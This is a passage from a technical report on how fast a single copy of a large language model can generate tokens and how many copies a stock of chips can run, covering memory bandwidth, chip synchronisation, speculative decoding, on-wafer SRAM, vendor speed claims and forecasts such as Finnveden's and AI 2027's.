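| HBM3 (baseline) | 4 | 96 GB | 5 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 3 |
| Memory stacked on the processor (3D-DRAM) | 30 | 36 GB | 12 |
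| Memory inside the processor (SRAM) | 117 | 0.5 GB | about 790 |
| SRAM across a whole silicon wafer | 2,250 | 11 GB | 37 |

The fastest memory holds so little that a large model needs many chips to fit. The baseline chips have larger but slower memory. Five of them can hold Llama 405B, but each would take more than 20 milliseconds to read its share of the model.

Davies and colleagues modelled two dense models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 405B, and one mixture of experts, DeepSeek-V3. Each pair of figures below gives the maximum speeds they found for a single copy on baseline chips, in tokens per second, first for a text of 4,000 tokens and then for one of 128,000.

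| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 / 378 | 1,200 / 990 | 2,100 / 1,900 |
| Llama 405B | 86 / 80 | 290 / 271 | 776 / 743 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 / 52 | 196 / 195 | 661 / 657 |

The middle row is easy to check. At 8 bits, Llama 405B has 405 gigabytes of weights, and 128 chips with 4 TB/s each read 512 TB/s together. For a short text,

reading: 405 GB ÷ 512 TB/s = 0.79 ms
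synchronisation: 126 layers × 3 × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 ms
total: 1.36 ms, or about 740 tokens a second.

Counting a terabyte as 2^40 bytes, about 10% more than a trillion, gives the table's figure of 776. AI 2027 estimates that people think at ten words a second, which would make 740 tokens a second about 55 times human speed.

Repeating the sum with other memory bandwidths and synchronisation times gives these speeds for the same model, in tokens per second:

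| Bandwidth per chip | 10 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds | 0.2 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 219 | 736 | 1,150 |
| 30 TB/s | 257 | 1,490 | 5,520 |
| Unlimited | 265 | 1,760 | 13,200 |

Raising memory bandwidth from 4 to 30 TB/s makes the system only 17% faster if each synchronisation takes 10 microseconds, but almost five times faster if it takes 0.2 microseconds. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that synchronisation must take about one microsecond or less for fast memory to be worth having. They also found that, with ordinary HBM3, 128 chips with slow synchronisation could outperform eight chips with very fast synchronisation, because reading from memory took up so much of the time.

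With the faster kinds of memory, the study puts the limit at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for texts of 128,000 tokens. It concludes that reaching 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that do more in parallel. At that speed, Llama 405B would have 100 microseconds per token for 378 synchronisations, or 0.26 microseconds each, even if reading the weights took no time. A model with fewer layers, or a method that generates several tokens in one pass, would ease that limit on the same hardware.

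The study's figures for DeepSeek-V3 proved far too low because its equations include the time to read all 671 billion of the model's weights for every token, although a single copy needs only a small part of them. In a later talk, *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam, one of the study's researchers, lists about 61 billion active weights and raises the maximum on 128 HBM3 chips from 661 to 2,400 tokens a second. Kimi-K2, with a trillion weights but only 43 billion active, reaches 2,600, more than three times the figure for Llama 405B. GPT-OSS-120B, with five billion active, reaches 5,000. Sankaralingam says that reaching 50,000 to 100,000 tokens a second will take new algorithms as well as flexible hardware.

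Other assumptions in the study make its predicted speeds too high. Davies and colleagues timed one of Llama 405B's multiplications on an H100. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but it took 736, mainly because software was slow to start it and the chip did not fetch data early enough. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip. For Llama 3 70B, LIMINAL predicted 1,053 tokens a second and the simulation predicted 463. The gap was smaller for the larger models. LIMINAL predicted 495 for Llama 405B and 537 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 283 and 342 in the simulation. A well-engineered system might therefore reach about half of LIMINAL's speed.

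While a chip waits for a synchronisation, it could fetch the next layer's weights, which don't depend on the result. LIMINAL and Erdil's model both make the pessimistic assumption that this doesn't happen, and add the waiting time to the reading time. Erdil notes that fetching early becomes practical when many chips share a model, because each chip's part of a layer is then small enough to fit in its on-chip memory. With Llama 405B on 128 chips, that part is 25 megabytes, and an H100 has 50 megabytes of suitable memory. If the 0.57 milliseconds of synchronisation overlapped completely with the 0.79 milliseconds of reading, the speed would rise from 740 to about 1,260 tokens a second.

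### Why Erdil's estimate is so much lower

Erdil's full model replaces the rings with measured delays from Nvidia's software. It gives at most 122 tokens a second for Llama 405B at 8 bits, on 48 H100s. That figure includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. This roughly doubles Llama 405B's speed. LIMINAL's figure of 776 does not include speculative decoding.

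Erdil's formulas make it possible to see where the time goes. They assume that an H100 reads at 75% of its rated bandwidth, that starting each operation takes 4 microseconds, and that every reduction takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus more for each extra chip and for crossing between machines. For 48 chips in six machines of eight, a reduction takes about 22 microseconds. One pass without speculative decoding then compares with the LIMINAL example as follows:

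| Part of the pass | Erdil, 48 H100s | LIMINAL, 128 baseline chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 3.4 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Starting operations | 2.0 ms | None |
| Combining results | 11.0 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Total | 16.5 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Tokens per second | 61 | 736 |

Reading accounts for only about a sixth of the difference. Combining results accounts for more than two-thirds, because Erdil's estimate includes 504 reductions of 22 microseconds each, while LIMINAL's includes 378 of 1.5 microseconds each. The longer delays in Erdil's estimate also explain the gap in reading time, since they make it pointless for the operator to add more chips.

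Part of the difference comes from older hardware. About 13 of the 22 microseconds are spent crossing between machines that hold eight GPUs each. Nvidia's later rack systems join 72 GPUs through fast switches, so a group of 48 GPUs can avoid that crossing. Software takes up much of the remaining time, starting small programs on each chip and making sure that every chip is ready before data moves. None of this is close to a physical limit, since light travels more than four kilometres through optical fibre in 22 microseconds and the chips are a few metres apart. Erdil's 122 tokens a second is a sensible estimate of what operators could achieve with H100s and standard software, but it is not a limit on how fast a copy of the model could ever run.

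### Cutting the waiting time

Until recently, companies had little reason to remove these delays. People read about four to seven tokens a second (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026, *SiFAR*), so they gain little from a chatbot that writes faster than that. But reasoning models and agents now produce long stretches of text that nobody reads, and each delay postpones the final answer. Sankaralingam (2026) argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that chip designers could have recognised the need for faster communication years before they acted on it.

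Taneja and colleagues measured how much all-reduces slow down H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with software that combines the whole forward pass into one program, which avoids the delay of starting hundreds of separate ones. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token, and eight took 1.43. All-reduces took up 30% of the eight-GPU time. To test their effect, the researchers skipped them, which makes the output useless, and speed rose by 43%. Even then, eight GPUs were only about 2.7 times as fast as one, so delays inside the chips and poor use of their memory were also slowing them down.

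The model has 32 layers and performs two all-reduces in each layer, so each all-reduce took about 6.7 microseconds. This is almost exactly the minimum Erdil assumed, and more than 30 times LIMINAL's figure of 0.2 microseconds for a system of this size.

Much of that time goes on checking. A GPU must not read its neighbours' results before they are complete, and no GPU may overwrite its own results while others are still reading them. Standard methods therefore make all the GPUs wait at a barrier before the exchange and at another after it. For the small messages that a single copy needs, Taneja and colleagues found that the barriers took 32 to 62% of the all-reduce. They made three changes:

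- Each GPU alternates between two storage areas. It can write new results to one while others read the old results from the other, so the second barrier is unnecessary.
- The network switch adds up the partial results as they pass through and sends each GPU only the total. This keeps the exchange fast with eight GPUs.
- Each GPU starts collecting results without waiting for the first barrier. A marker sent with the data shows whether all the results were ready, and if they weren't, the GPUs repeat the exchange. This seldom happens, because GPUs doing identical work stay closely in step.

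Together the changes cut all-reduce time by up to 52%. Overall speed rose by 18.6% for the small model and by 13.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, a large mixture of experts. Each all-reduce in the small model now takes about 3.2 microseconds, half of what Erdil treated as a fixed minimum. That is still twice what LIMINAL assumes for 128 chips, even though Taneja and colleagues used only eight. If 128 chips could match 3.2 microseconds, Llama 405B would run at about 500 tokens a second in the earlier example, instead of 740.

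*Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) also addresses these delays. It builds faster exchanges on top of Nvidia's standard communication library and adds them to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. How much this helps depends on what else slows the system down. In an example from *flash-comm* (2026), all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds in each decoding step, so removing them would have raised speed by only about 13%. When tuning a model for a single copy, LMSYS (2026) found that the main remaining delays came from reading weights and starting operations. According to PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026), removing such software delays and unnecessary data copying helped engineers run Qwen3.5-397B at 580 tokens a second on GPUs.

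New chips could reduce the time per token more than better software on existing ones. *RPU* (2026) proposes a processor made of many small chips, with far more memory bandwidth relative to its computing power than a GPU has. In simulation, it ran Llama 405B with up to 45 times lower latency than a group of H100s using the same power.

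## How the fastest systems exceed ordinary decoding speeds

Large commercial models typically generate 40 to 55 tokens a second, but in 2026 a few services ran single copies at 750 to 1,200. Some of these services get several tokens from each forward pass. Others read less data per pass or keep the weights in memory that is much faster than HBM.

### Speculative decoding

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to produce one. If the tokens already exist, the model can process them in a single pass, as it does with a prompt, and the chips read the weights only once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this to speed up a large model with the help of a small one. In the version that Erdil describes, each cycle has five steps:

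1. A small, fast draft model writes γ (gamma) tokens one after another. The software records the probability q that the draft model gave each token.
2. The large model processes all γ tokens in one pass, which shows the probability p that it would have given each of them.
3. Working from left to right, the software keeps a token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement at random, giving each possible token a chance proportional to p − q, or no chance if p − q is negative.
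5. The draft model starts again from the new end of the text.

The output follows the large model's own probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8, so 60% of cycles produce an accepted "cat". Another 20% produce an accepted "dog". The remaining 20% end in a rejection, and the replacement is always "dog", because it is the only word that the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The output is therefore "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%.

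In this example, the software accepts 80% of the draft tokens. Let α (alpha) be this acceptance rate, and assume it is the same for every token. A cycle always yields one token, because even a rejection brings a replacement. It yields a second token with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on, so the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

1 + α + α² + … + α^(γ−1) = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α).

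Leviathan and colleagues use γ+1 in place of γ because the checking pass also gives probabilities for the token after the draft, so the software can add a bonus token if it accepts the whole draft. The table shows both counts for α = 0.8. The last column uses Erdil's count and assumes that drafting one token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model.

| Tokens drafted (γ) | Tokens per pass (Erdil) | With bonus token | Speed-up |
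|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 3.69 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 4.57 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 4.95 | 2.5 |

Speculative decoding works because many tokens are easy for a small model to predict, but the system still has to wait for the large model wherever the small one is wrong. Longer drafts take more time to produce, yet each pass of the large model can't yield more than 1/(1−α) tokens on average, where α is the probability that it accepts a drafted token. With α = 0.8, that limit is five tokens.

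In one of Leviathan and colleagues' examples of speculative decoding, a model wrote a 38-token sentence in nine passes. On translation and summarising with an 11-billion-weight model, the method was two to three times as fast as ordinary decoding. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, Erdil's model of H100s predicts that using Llama 3 8B as the draft model would raise Llama 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a roughly similar cost per token, and Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95. The larger model gains more because the draft model takes less time to run relative to it.

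### Drafting a whole block at once

An ordinary draft model also writes one token at a time, so designers keep it very small, and its drafts are poor. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) replaces it with a model that drafts a whole block in one pass. The block starts with the last confirmed token, followed by 15 blanks. The draft model fills all the blanks at once, the large model checks them in a single pass, and the software keeps the tokens before the first error. The large model's own token at the position of the error starts the next block.

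DFlash's draft model for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has only five layers. It can draft well because it receives intermediate results from inside Qwen3-8B, which contain information about several tokens ahead. DFlash averaged 4.9 times the ordinary speed when Qwen3-8B always picked the most likely token, and 4.1 times when it sampled at random. Without the intermediate results, the speed-up was only two to three times. On one B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a single copy working on mathematics problems went from 230 to 1,175 tokens a second.

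The gain depends on the task. In a smaller experiment, DFlash was 4.7 times as fast as ordinary decoding on mathematics but only 2.4 times as fast on chat. The gain also tends to fall as the text grows. With a draft model trained on short texts, Chen and colleagues got 4.5 tokens per cycle after 1,000 tokens of a government report, but only 2.1 after 32,000. Further training on long texts raised the 2.1 to 3.6.

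Checking drafts takes extra arithmetic, which adds almost no time when a chip serves one copy and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. On a busy chip, it takes time away from other copies. The speed-up on mathematics fell from 5.1 to 2.8 times when the B200 served 32 copies at once. An older method, EAGLE-3, made a busy system slower than ordinary decoding when it checked 60 draft tokens per pass. *DScale* (2026) measured DFlash with 16 requests at once on an A100. Checking took 83% of the GPU's working time and drafting took 11%, so even instant drafting would have saved little time.

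### Text diffusion models

DFlash's draft model is a small text diffusion model. A larger diffusion model can write the final text itself. It starts with a block of blanks and can fill in many of them in each pass. If it fills 32 blanks in eight passes, it produces four tokens per pass, but if it needs 32 passes, it produces one token per pass, like an ordinary model.

A diffusion model chooses the tokens in each round separately, so if a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may write "New Angeles". More rounds reduce such errors but make the model slower. Chen and colleagues report that open diffusion models generally write worse text than the best ordinary ones and often need many rounds. LLaDA, the first of these with billions of weights, performed about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker than the best models.

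When a diffusion model only writes drafts, its mistakes slow decoding but don't lower the quality of the output, because the large model rejects them. *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) applies the same accept-and-reject rule to a diffusion language model. These checks fix inconsistent tokens but don't restore the serial depth a model loses by filling in blanks in parallel.

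### Fewer bits and fewer weights

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so formats such as MXFP4 give each small group of weights a shared scale factor. Four-bit storage cuts the data read per pass to a quarter of what 16-bit weights need, but it doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another. For Llama 3 70B at a sensible balance of speed and cost, Erdil estimates 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, so the 4-bit model is only about 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit one.

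Rounding can also harm the model. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports that rounding all of its trillion-weight model to four bits made it worse at complex reasoning and coding. Xiaomi used four bits only for the experts, the blocks that hold most of the weights in a mixture of experts, and trained the model to tolerate the rounding. In the company's own tests, the result performs about as well as the 8-bit version.

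A mixture of experts reads few weights for a single token, but speculative decoding loses some of this saving. It checks many tokens in one pass, and different tokens use different experts, so each pass has to read more weights. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, or 3%. If 16 tokens chose their experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that together they would use about 40% of the experts. Real tokens probably share more experts than that. Still, DFlash was 5.1 times as fast as ordinary decoding on the dense Qwen3-8B and only 3.5 times as fast on a Qwen3 mixture of experts, though it produced about eight tokens per cycle on both. Part of that gap may come from the larger draft model used with the mixture of experts.

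### Weights in on-chip memory

SRAM, the memory inside a processor, is far faster than HBM but takes up much more silicon per bit. The American chip company Cerebras makes room for it by turning a whole silicon wafer into one chip instead of cutting it into dozens. According to Cerebras (2026), its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM next to 900,000 small cores, which together read 21 petabytes a second. That is more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

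A large model needs many wafers. Cerebras spreads the layers across them by pipeline parallelism, which doesn't by itself speed up a single copy. Each copy runs fast because each wafer reads its layers almost instantly and doesn't have to combine results with another chip within a layer. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call the links between wafers the weakest part of the design, at only 150 gigabytes a second. That is enough for a pipeline, because the intermediate result for one token of Llama 405B is about 33 kilobytes, which such a link could carry in 0.2 microseconds, not counting fixed delays.

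In late 2024, Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights at 969 tokens a second, or about one per millisecond. At the WSE-3's full bandwidth, reading all 810 gigabytes of weights would take 39 microseconds. The arithmetic would take about 52 microseconds, based on Xie and colleagues' estimate of the wafer's real computing speed. If each pass produced one token, reading and arithmetic took less than a tenth of the time, and most of the rest was probably spent moving data and coordinating the cores. Erdil found a similar pattern at Groq, another maker of SRAM chips. Its chips have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but its service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware. Both companies may therefore be able to run faster without faster memory.

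The main drawback is limited memory capacity. A WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, while one recent Nvidia GPU package has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system and its supporting computer cost $450,000.

### Measured speeds

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its first model on Cerebras hardware. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports speeds of over 1,000 tokens a second. The model is smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex and meant for quick code edits. At launch, OpenAI offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and, through its API, to a few partners.

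In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model. The fast version also runs on Cerebras wafers and produces up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says it has the same weights and precision as the standard version. OpenAI opened it to selected customers and gave no price. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced an equivalent for GPT-6.

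Xiaomi reached a higher speed in June without special chips. It reports that its trillion-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, with peaks of about 1,200, on one machine with eight ordinary GPUs. The fast version is about ten times as fast as the standard one and costs three times as much per token. Access lasted from 9 to 23 June, and customers had to apply for it.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and most are maximums, so actual speeds can be lower. For example, Anthropic sold a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the usual price for 2.5 times the speed. Using data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, Xie and colleagues found that standard Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens a second in May 2026. Fast mode had once exceeded 100 tokens a second but had dropped to about 70, only 1.75 times the standard speed.

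Newer fast modes are cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Claude Opus 5, gives a standard speed of 52.8 tokens a second, so a 2.5-fold speed-up would give about 130.

The table converts these speeds to multiples of human speed, using AI 2027's figures of ten words a second for thought and one word a second for fast typing.

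| Service | Hardware | Tokens/s | × thought | × typing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard (May 2026) | Not stated | 40 | 3 | 30 | Standard |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (May 2026) | Not stated | 70 | 5 | 53 | 6 × standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (August 2026) | Cerebras wafers | Up to 750 | 56 | 563 | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark (February 2026) | Cerebras wafers | Over 1,000 | 75 | 750 | Part of ChatGPT Pro |
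| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed (June 2026) | Eight GPUs | 1,000–1,200 | 75–90 | 750–900 | 3 × standard |

The fastest services are in the upper half of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, and standard Claude is below it, if human speed is taken to be AI 2027's rate of thought. Even MiMo's peak speed would have to rise about 110-fold to reach Bostrom's 10,000 times human speed. Standard speeds are not much higher than the roughly 33 tokens a second implied by Amodei's 2024 footnote, which fits his remark that larger models and faster chips had roughly cancelled out. The big gains came from services that offer higher speed as a separate product.

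### How MiMo passed LIMINAL's limit

Davies and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no hardware with HBM3 could reach 1,000 tokens a second on large models with long texts. Their limit for DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips was 52 tokens a second. MiMo, a larger model, runs about 20 times as fast on eight GPUs.

Most of the difference comes from the study's assumptions about the model and the chips. It assumed that every pass reads every expert's weights, that the weights are stored at 8 bits, and that each chip has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Sankaralingam points out that a B200 has 8 TB/s. The study's chip corresponds to one piece of silicon, and a B200 contains two. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time for a trillion-weight model on eight chips. It assumes that 43 billion weights are active per token and counts only the time spent reading weights.

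| Assumption changed | Data read per pass | Reading time | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 31 ms | 32 |
| Only active weights read | 43 GB | 1.3 ms | 740 |
| 8 TB/s per GPU | 43 GB | 0.67 ms | 1,490 |
| 4-bit weights | 22 GB | 0.34 ms | 2,980 |

The speed in the last row is slightly too high for MiMo, which uses four bits only for its experts. Waiting for other chips would add about 0.4 milliseconds, assuming 61 layers, two exchanges per layer and the 3.2 microseconds per exchange that Taneja and colleagues achieved.

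The study also assumed one token per pass, whereas MiMo uses a version of DFlash. If each pass yields four tokens, each pass can take four milliseconds and the copy will still write 1,000 tokens a second. That leaves time for software delays and for reading the extra experts needed to check the drafted tokens, so Xiaomi's figure is believable. But it may not hold for very long texts, which Davies and colleagues had in mind, because drafts tend to get worse as texts grow.

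### What faster decoding leaves unchanged

An AI agent spends part of its time running programs and tests, searching the web and reading the results, rather than generating tokens. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with the standard version on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as legal and financial documents. Ultrafast generates tokens up to 14 times as fast but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model spends more of its time generating text, Ultrafast was 6.9 times as fast.

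Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the time spent on work other than token generation. If token generation really was 14 times as fast on GDP-Val, other work took about 11.5% of the original time and about 65% of the new time. Even instant token generation would then have made the whole job only 8.7 times as fast. If token generation was only ten times as fast, other work took about 9% of the original time, and the limit for the whole job is between 11 and 12 times the original speed.

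According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the speed-up applies mainly to the tokens a model writes, not to the wait for the first token. An agent that loads a large body of code or receives a long test report must process it before it can reply. Messages between the agent's software and the model add further delay. Techzine reports that when OpenAI released Codex-Spark, it cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and halved the time to the first token.

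The time an agent spends running tests can matter more than its decoding speed. Suppose an agent takes 2 seconds to read a result, 30 seconds to write 1,500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and 20 seconds to run its tests. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes 2 seconds and the whole step falls from 52 seconds to 24. If the tests take ten minutes, the same change shortens the step by less than 5%.

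## How many copies a stock of chips can run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, and when training ends, the chips can do other work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs but need only a few dozen to run one. The argument is older than language models. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software. People could then probably run many copies of the first such system almost at once.

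### Train once, run many

Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, turned the argument into a formula. Suppose a model has p weights, and generating one token takes k operations per weight. The Chinchilla scaling rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, recommends training on about m = 20 tokens of text per weight. Each training token costs three times as much as a generated one, because the chips must also work backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust the weights. The whole training run therefore takes

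3 × kp × mp operations.

If training lasts N seconds, the same chips working at the same rate can afterwards generate

3mp ÷ N tokens per second.

The number of copies grows with p. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute to run but a hundred times as much to train, so if training takes equally long, the chips used to train it can run ten times as many copies.

Finnveden estimated that the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) could perform 4×10^21 operations a second, and assumed that a quarter of them trained one model for a year. With k = 4, which allows for chips doing useful arithmetic only half the time, this is enough to train a model with 11 trillion weights. The chips used for training could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

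Finnveden meant this as a rough minimum for any model the world could afford to train. A larger training run would leave enough chips for even more copies. A smaller one would produce a model that takes less compute to run, and most of the world's chips would be free to run it. The minimum depends on models still needing a lot of training text. If a better method needed only a tenth as much, m would fall to 2 and the training chips could run only a tenth as many copies. Training a small model on much more text than Chinchilla recommends raises both m and the number of copies.

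If each token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, 23 million tokens a second would equal the work of 23 million researchers. That is far more than the number of human AI researchers, so AI would already be doing more research than people. Finnveden concluded that when AI overtakes human researchers, the average token will still be worth less than a second of their thought, and the AI systems will make up the difference by thinking for longer, dividing up tasks and trying many solutions.

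When an AI company finishes a model, it usually needs some of its training chips to prepare the next one, and it has other chips that already serve customers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, of about 100 billion generated tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training takes three times as much computation per token as generation, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as generating 30 trillion. If a company splits its chips evenly between training and generation in this way, stopping all training would only double the number of copies it could run.

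### Increasing returns

According to Epoch, the even split arises because companies can exchange one kind of computation for the other. They can reduce the computation needed to run a model by training a small one for longer or on a larger model's outputs. They can also use less computation for training and let the model think for longer or make several attempts.

Epoch AI uses this exchange to argue that doubling the number of chips can more than double what AI systems produce. Let T be the computation spent on training and I the computation spent on running the model. The argument makes two assumptions:

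1. Running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much, so output is proportional to I.
2. Multiplying T by ten has the same effect on output as multiplying I by 10^c, for some constant c.

Together they make output proportional to I × T^c. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If a company doubles its chips, it can double both I and T, which quadruples its output if c = 1. If the output is more chips, growth keeps accelerating, because each doubling of the stock also improves the models that make the next chips.

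Epoch accepts that this can't continue forever. The tradeoff between training and running compute usually works over only a few powers of ten, and generating an original token must take at least about one operation, however good the training. For the argument to work, the tradeoff only has to hold within some range, where returns would increase for a number of doublings and then stop increasing. The first assumption is at least as doubtful. It is reasonable for a company serving a million separate customers, as in Gustafson's version of parallel computing, but a million copies working on one problem may not produce a million times as much as one.

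### Sharing the weights but not the cache

Finnveden's calculation counts only arithmetic, although a footnote warns that many GPUs lack the memory for large models. To keep its arithmetic units busy during decoding, a chip has to serve hundreds of copies in each pass, which is called batching. The copies share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache, so memory fills up:

copies that fit = (total memory − weights) ÷ cache per copy.

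For Llama 405B, Davies and colleagues calculate that the cache for a text of 64,000 tokens takes 15.75 gigabytes. The caches for 32 such copies take 504 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. The next table shows the researchers' results from filling the memory of 128 baseline chips, each with 96 gigabytes. The cache sizes and copy counts follow from their figures.

| Length of text | Cache per copy | Copies | Tokens/s per copy | Total tokens/s |
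|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 GB | 12,000 | 28 | 337,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 31.5 GB | 380 | 42 | 16,000 |

The longer text barely slows a copy running alone on all the chips, but it reduces the number of copies 32-fold and total output about 21-fold.

When memory is full, each pass has to read all of it. At 4 TB/s, a chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read 96 gigabytes, which explains the speed of 42 tokens a second in the second row. The speed would be about the same for any model that filled the memory. With 12,000 copies, the arithmetic takes about 34 milliseconds, longer than the reading, so each copy runs at 28 tokens a second.

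Better model design can save a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights than Llama 405B but stores its keys and values in a compressed form. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the same 128 chips can hold about 2,700 copies of it, seven times as many as of Llama 405B. Copies that start from the same instructions or code can also share that part of the cache. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which throughput rose by 254% when the system could reuse stored results for half of the text. Agents working together on one program would benefit more from this sharing than users asking unrelated questions.

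### Trading speed for copies

Running a copy at the highest possible speed means giving up nearly all the others, but slowing each copy slightly brings most of them back. In the limit study's example of Llama 3 70B with 4,000-token texts, reducing each copy's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second raised throughput per watt nearly 30-fold. Davies and colleagues call this a reduction of about 10%, though it is closer to 7%.

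The figures are consistent with an increase from one copy to 32. With one copy, a pass takes 0.49 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for chips to exchange results. Each copy's cache is only about 0.7 gigabytes, so reading 31 more caches across 128 chips adds about 0.04 milliseconds. The operator gets 32 times as many copies, each 93% as fast, using nearly the same power.

Adding copies beyond 32 slows each one much more. Filling the memory allows about 19,500 copies at 42 tokens a second each. Compared with 32 copies, total output is 13 times higher, but each copy runs 45 times slower. Long texts also remove most of the gain from running copies together. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the study's equations give 32 copies just under 600 tokens a second each, compared with 1,900 for one copy alone. The gain was also smaller for Llama 405B, even with short texts.

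### When nobody is waiting

Most serving software is designed to give people the first word quickly and the rest at a steady pace. An agent needs neither, because its software waits for the complete answer before acting. Lian and colleagues measured how much throughput a system loses by meeting these targets anyway. They ran Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, with sessions based on recorded agent work. They removed the pauses between requests, which makes any loss as large as possible.

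The main overhead comes from long prompts. If the chips process a 64,000-token prompt in one go, all the other copies have to wait. Serving software therefore splits the prompt into chunks and lets the other copies generate tokens in between. Smaller chunks shorten the interruptions, but the chips have to read the weights again for each chunk. The table compares the smallest chunks, of 512 tokens, with no chunking.

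| Length of text | Tokens/s with small chunks | Tokens/s without chunks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,440 | 6,400 | 15% |
| 32,000 tokens | 3,490 | 5,820 | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 2,050 | 5,130 | 60% |

Ordinary production systems use larger chunks and lose much less throughput. With chunks of 8,192 tokens and 64,000-token texts, removing the limit raised throughput by 20.4% for agents but only 1.9% for simulated chat users, whose pauses between messages left the chips partly idle. The researchers' prototype gained 5.3% over SGLang, a common serving program, and 1% over another system. They regard 5.3% as conservative because irregular batches interfered with the way SGLang prepares GPU work in advance. Even a 20% gain is small compared with the gains available from batching or a more compact cache.

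Without chunks, throughput stopped rising at 128 simultaneous sessions, when the caches had filled the memory. Each session then ran at about 40 tokens a second. Lian and colleagues also tried to add speculative decoding, but the draft model needed its own cache and the system ran out of memory. When a chip's memory is full, using speculative decoding to speed up each copy leaves room for fewer copies.

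### AI 2027's forecast

The best-known attempt to estimate both the speed and the number of copies is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean imagines an inference chip that a leading AI company might design for its own use by 2027. It has as much silicon as 60 H100s and the arithmetic capacity of 100, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB/s. The model it runs has ten trillion weights, which take up five terabytes when stored at 4 bits each.

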